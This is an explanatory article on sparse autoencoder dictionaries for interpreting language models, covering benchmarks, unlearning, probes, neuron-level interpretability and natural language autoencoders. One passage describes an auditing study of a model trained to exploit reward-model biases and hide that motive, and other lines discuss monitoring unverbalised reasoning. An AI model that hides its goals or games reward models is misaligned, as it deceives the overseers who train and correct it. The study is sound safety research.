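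### What SAEBench measures

The SAEBench benchmark has eight evaluations, only one of which concerns reconstruction.

| Evaluation | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | A written description of an atom predicts which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | One or a few atoms are enough to detect a known concept |
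| Absorption | Atoms for a word's first letter stay active on all words with that letter |
| RAVEL | Changing some atoms moves Paris to Japan, but its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing one concept's atoms harms the classifier for that concept and no others |
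| Unlearning | Suppressing some atoms removes hazardous biology knowledge but spares other subjects |

In one test of spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researchers then remove the atoms most related to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6.

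Karvonen and colleagues evaluated over 200 dictionaries for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 atoms, of which 20 to 1,000 were active. Differences between dictionaries were clearest among the largest ones for Gemma. With 40 to 200 active atoms, nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries did best on five of the eight evaluations, although TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations better. The nested dictionaries led by 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. ReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations worst, but those with more than 200 active atoms were the best at detecting concepts with a single atom.

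### Which scores improve with size

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 atoms, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved in every design. Absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in nested dictionaries. Spurious correlation removal also worsened in most designs, but generally improved in nested ones.

The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied how many atoms they removed, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because 20 atoms are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect feature splitting, since a concept divided among many narrow atoms is harder to remove by deleting only a few. Training may also contribute, because dictionaries of all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, which left the larger ones with less training per atom.

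Some of the scores are noisy. Sparse probing scores barely differ between dictionary designs, sizes or numbers of active atoms, though every dictionary scored higher than single entries of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. The unlearning score depends on one set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B performed too poorly on the other sets for them to be used. In Pythia, the nested dictionaries lost their advantage in spurious correlation removal, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly.

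A dictionary can also score well because of a defect. In Karvonen and colleagues' first release, ReLU dictionaries appeared to have less absorption than other designs. After improving the training recipe, the researchers found that ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption. They believe the earlier ones scored well because so many of their atoms were dead.

### Removing knowledge with dictionaries of different sizes

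Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested dictionary size on a single practical task in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget one author at a time. To do this, they found the atoms that were more active on questions about that author than about others, and suppressed the top 50 to 500. They measured selectivity, which is the rise in loss on the author to be forgotten divided by the rise on the authors to be retained.

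| Atoms | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8,000 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32,000 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped in the two largest models and hurt slightly in the smallest. The result for GPT-2 Medium is uncertain because a second calculation, using median perplexities (another measure of prediction error), gave 2.5 for the smallest dictionary and 2.4 for the largest.

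Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to better separation. They took the 2,048 atoms most specific to the author to be forgotten, and measured the overlap between those active on that author and those active on other authors. As the dictionary grew, the overlap fell from 90% to 47% in GPT-2 Large but rose from 89% to almost 100% in GPT-2 Small.

The study's dictionaries differ in more than size. They all use a ReLU gate, but for the GPT-2 models, the L1 penalty's weight is 16 times smaller in the largest dictionary than in the smallest. The penalty also applies to the average coefficient instead of the sum. If that average runs over all atoms, the penalty on each atom's coefficient is 256 times weaker in the largest dictionary than in the smallest for the GPT-2 models, and 16 times weaker for Llama. Larger dictionaries may therefore have had more active atoms, but Hatua and colleagues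 report neither the number of active atoms nor the variance explained.

Better reconstruction alone could also raise selectivity, because the test replaces the activations with reconstructions and compares the result with the original model. Suppose reconstruction error adds 1 to the loss on all authors, and suppression adds another 2 on the chosen author. Selectivity is then 3/1 = 3. If a different dictionary's reconstruction error added only 0.5, its selectivity would be 2.5/0.5 = 5, even if its atoms were no more specific.

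A more selective dictionary can still do more damage. In Llama, the smallest dictionary raised perplexity on retained authors by 3.0 and the largest by 23.8. The largest scored higher on selectivity because it raised perplexity on the forgotten author by 132.7, compared with 8.2 for the smallest. Someone who needs the model to keep working might prefer the smaller dictionary, or weaker suppression with the larger one.

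### Comparison with linear classifiers

A researcher who already knows which concept to detect, and has labelled examples of it, can train a linear classifier (a linear probe) on the activations without any dictionary. A single atom with a JumpReLU gate is also a linear classifier, because it is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold. But its weights were trained to help with reconstruction rather than to detect the concept, so the probe should usually be more accurate on text like its training examples.

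Using many atoms narrows the gap between a classifier on the coefficients and a probe on the activations, but doesn't close it. A probe with weights w computes w · x = w · x̂ + w · e, where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x and e is the residual error. The classifier can reproduce the first term by giving each atom dᵢ the weight w · dᵢ. It can't reproduce the second term directly, so it may miss a concept represented in the error.

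Dictionaries can help because the gate can remove irrelevant variation, and because a classifier restricted to a few atoms is less prone to overfitting when labels are scarce. People can also inspect the atoms. If a toxicity classifier relies on an atom for a particular dialect, a researcher can notice that before deploying the classifier. This is harder to see in a plain probe's weights.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change of strategy, from ambitious reverse engineering of networks to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress with experiments.

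### Training for the network's predictions

If the aim is to preserve what the network does, one can train the dictionary for that instead of for variance. End-to-end training puts the reconstruction into the network, runs the remaining layers and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. A typical loss is

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) + λ × (number of active atoms)

Here p(x) is the network's distribution over next tokens with the original activation, and p(x̂) is the distribution with the reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far p(x̂) is from p(x), and is zero if they are identical.

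For a small error e = x − x̂, the first term is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Ordinary training weights all directions equally. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. An error of 0.1 along the first and an error of 1 along the second each add 0.5 to the KL divergence, but the squared error of the second is 100 times larger. End-to-end training would use atoms to reduce both errors equally, while ordinary training would use them to reduce the second.

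Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. He added that studying circuits requires dictionaries at several layers at once, which could make predictions even worse. Neel Nanda guessed in reply that dictionaries could be useful anyway.

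End-to-end training also has drawbacks. Each update has to run the later layers forwards and backwards, so shuffled activations stored on disk are no longer enough. A reconstruction can also produce the right predictions while being quite different from the original activations, because later layers may respond to both in the same way. And the loss doesn't reward reconstructing information that doesn't affect the predictions, though a monitor may need that information, for example if a model represents a suspicion that it rarely acts on. Gemma Scope 2 uses end-to-end training only for a short final stage after ordinary training, which limits these problems but doesn't remove them.

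### Reading neurons directly

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but in late 2026 several researchers argued that this view was mistaken. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate came from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B.

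Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also revisited the early evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah had found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination. In a version of Inception with a modified architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

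Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the more systematic evidence. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its neurons. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge with a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

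Unlike a dictionary, the full set of neurons in an MLP layer reproduces the layer's output with no residual error, because the output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector, plus any constant offset. But someone may have to read many neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and left an always-on expert untouched. That is several times as many neurons as there are atoms in a typical sparse code, and they describe only what one layer adds to the residual stream, not everything in it.

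Larger models also need more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so each token takes more work to explain.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one job for a neuron. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic when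 judged by its inputs, but its output is easy to describe. A researcher tracing how the model produces a name can use that neuron as it is, but one who wants to detect password cracking can't.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that atoms persist across dictionary sizes in embedding models. This supports the view that large dictionaries with enough active atoms recover real features, but an atom can be stable without being useful for a given task. A direct test would compare neurons with a large nested dictionary on the same model, at the same number of active units and the same rise in loss.

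### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the list of atoms with a written explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes an explanation of under 500 tokens. The second reconstructs the activation from the explanation alone, and training rewards explanations that make this reconstruction accurate.

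These autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations scaled to length 1. This is similar to the range for Koriagin and colleagues' Llama dictionaries, though the models and layers differ.

Scores on tests of what the explanations contain improved during training as the variance explained rose. In one test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. But the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models and still did best on four of the five tests, though this comparison is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ. The writing in the explanations got worse during training, and the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat. In some early runs that skipped an initial stage of training on summaries, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising.

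Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method with a dictionary on an auditing task. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, and to hide this motive. AI agents had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the text explanations. Without the explanations, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

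The dictionary did not reliably help. It had an atom for chocolate in recipes, one of the odd behaviours the biases caused, but apparently none for reward-model bias itself. Explaining more variance on general text might not have added the missing concept. In an earlier experiment, agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the documents that described the biases.

Text explanations of activations can contain invented details. Each one also takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so explaining every token of a long conversation would take too much compute. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across tokens and check them with other methods, including dictionaries.

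*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring reasoning that models don't put into words. The change reflects a judgement about which work will help soonest, and doesn't show that better dictionaries are impossible.

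### Choosing a size and a number of active atoms

A large nested dictionary with 50 to 150 active atoms is a sensible starting point for discovery, when nobody has yet listed the concepts of interest. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that range as a compromise, because using fewer active atoms often makes each one easier to interpret, while using more reduces absorption. The dictionary's size should depend on the data available. Koriagin and colleagues estimate that 65,000 atoms need about 80 million distinct activations. These should include activations from the kind of text being studied, even if adding them lowers the variance explained on general text. Training a second dictionary from a different random start would show which atoms recur, and a researcher could examine those first.

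Monitoring usually starts from a known concept, so a plain probe should be the first choice if labelled examples exist. Without labels, an atom or a neuron may work. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without labels generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Anyone who uses an atom should test it on varied examples of the concept and count the misses, because absorption doesn't show up in the examples that activate the atom most. If the atom misses too many, a smaller or nested dictionary, or one with more active atoms, may work better. A larger dictionary need not take more compute to run, because monitoring one atom with a fixed threshold requires only that atom's encoder row. A dictionary trained on averaged activations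 may be better for detecting properties of a whole passage.

Accurate reconstruction matters most for circuit analysis, because errors from several layers can add up. If dictionaries at ten layers each raise the loss by 0.05 and the effects add, the total rise is 0.5, and the circuit describes a much weaker model. It is therefore better to use a larger number of active atoms, perhaps 100 to 200, and to compare dictionaries by how much the loss rises when those at all the layers are inserted at once. At MLP layers, an atom in an ordinary dictionary also typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back through the layer can produce an intractably large circuit (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Their alternative, the transcoder, predicts the MLP layer's output from its input through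 a sparse code, so each connection from input to atom is a simple weighted sum. Using neurons instead of atoms avoids reconstruction error altogether but requires many more units per token.
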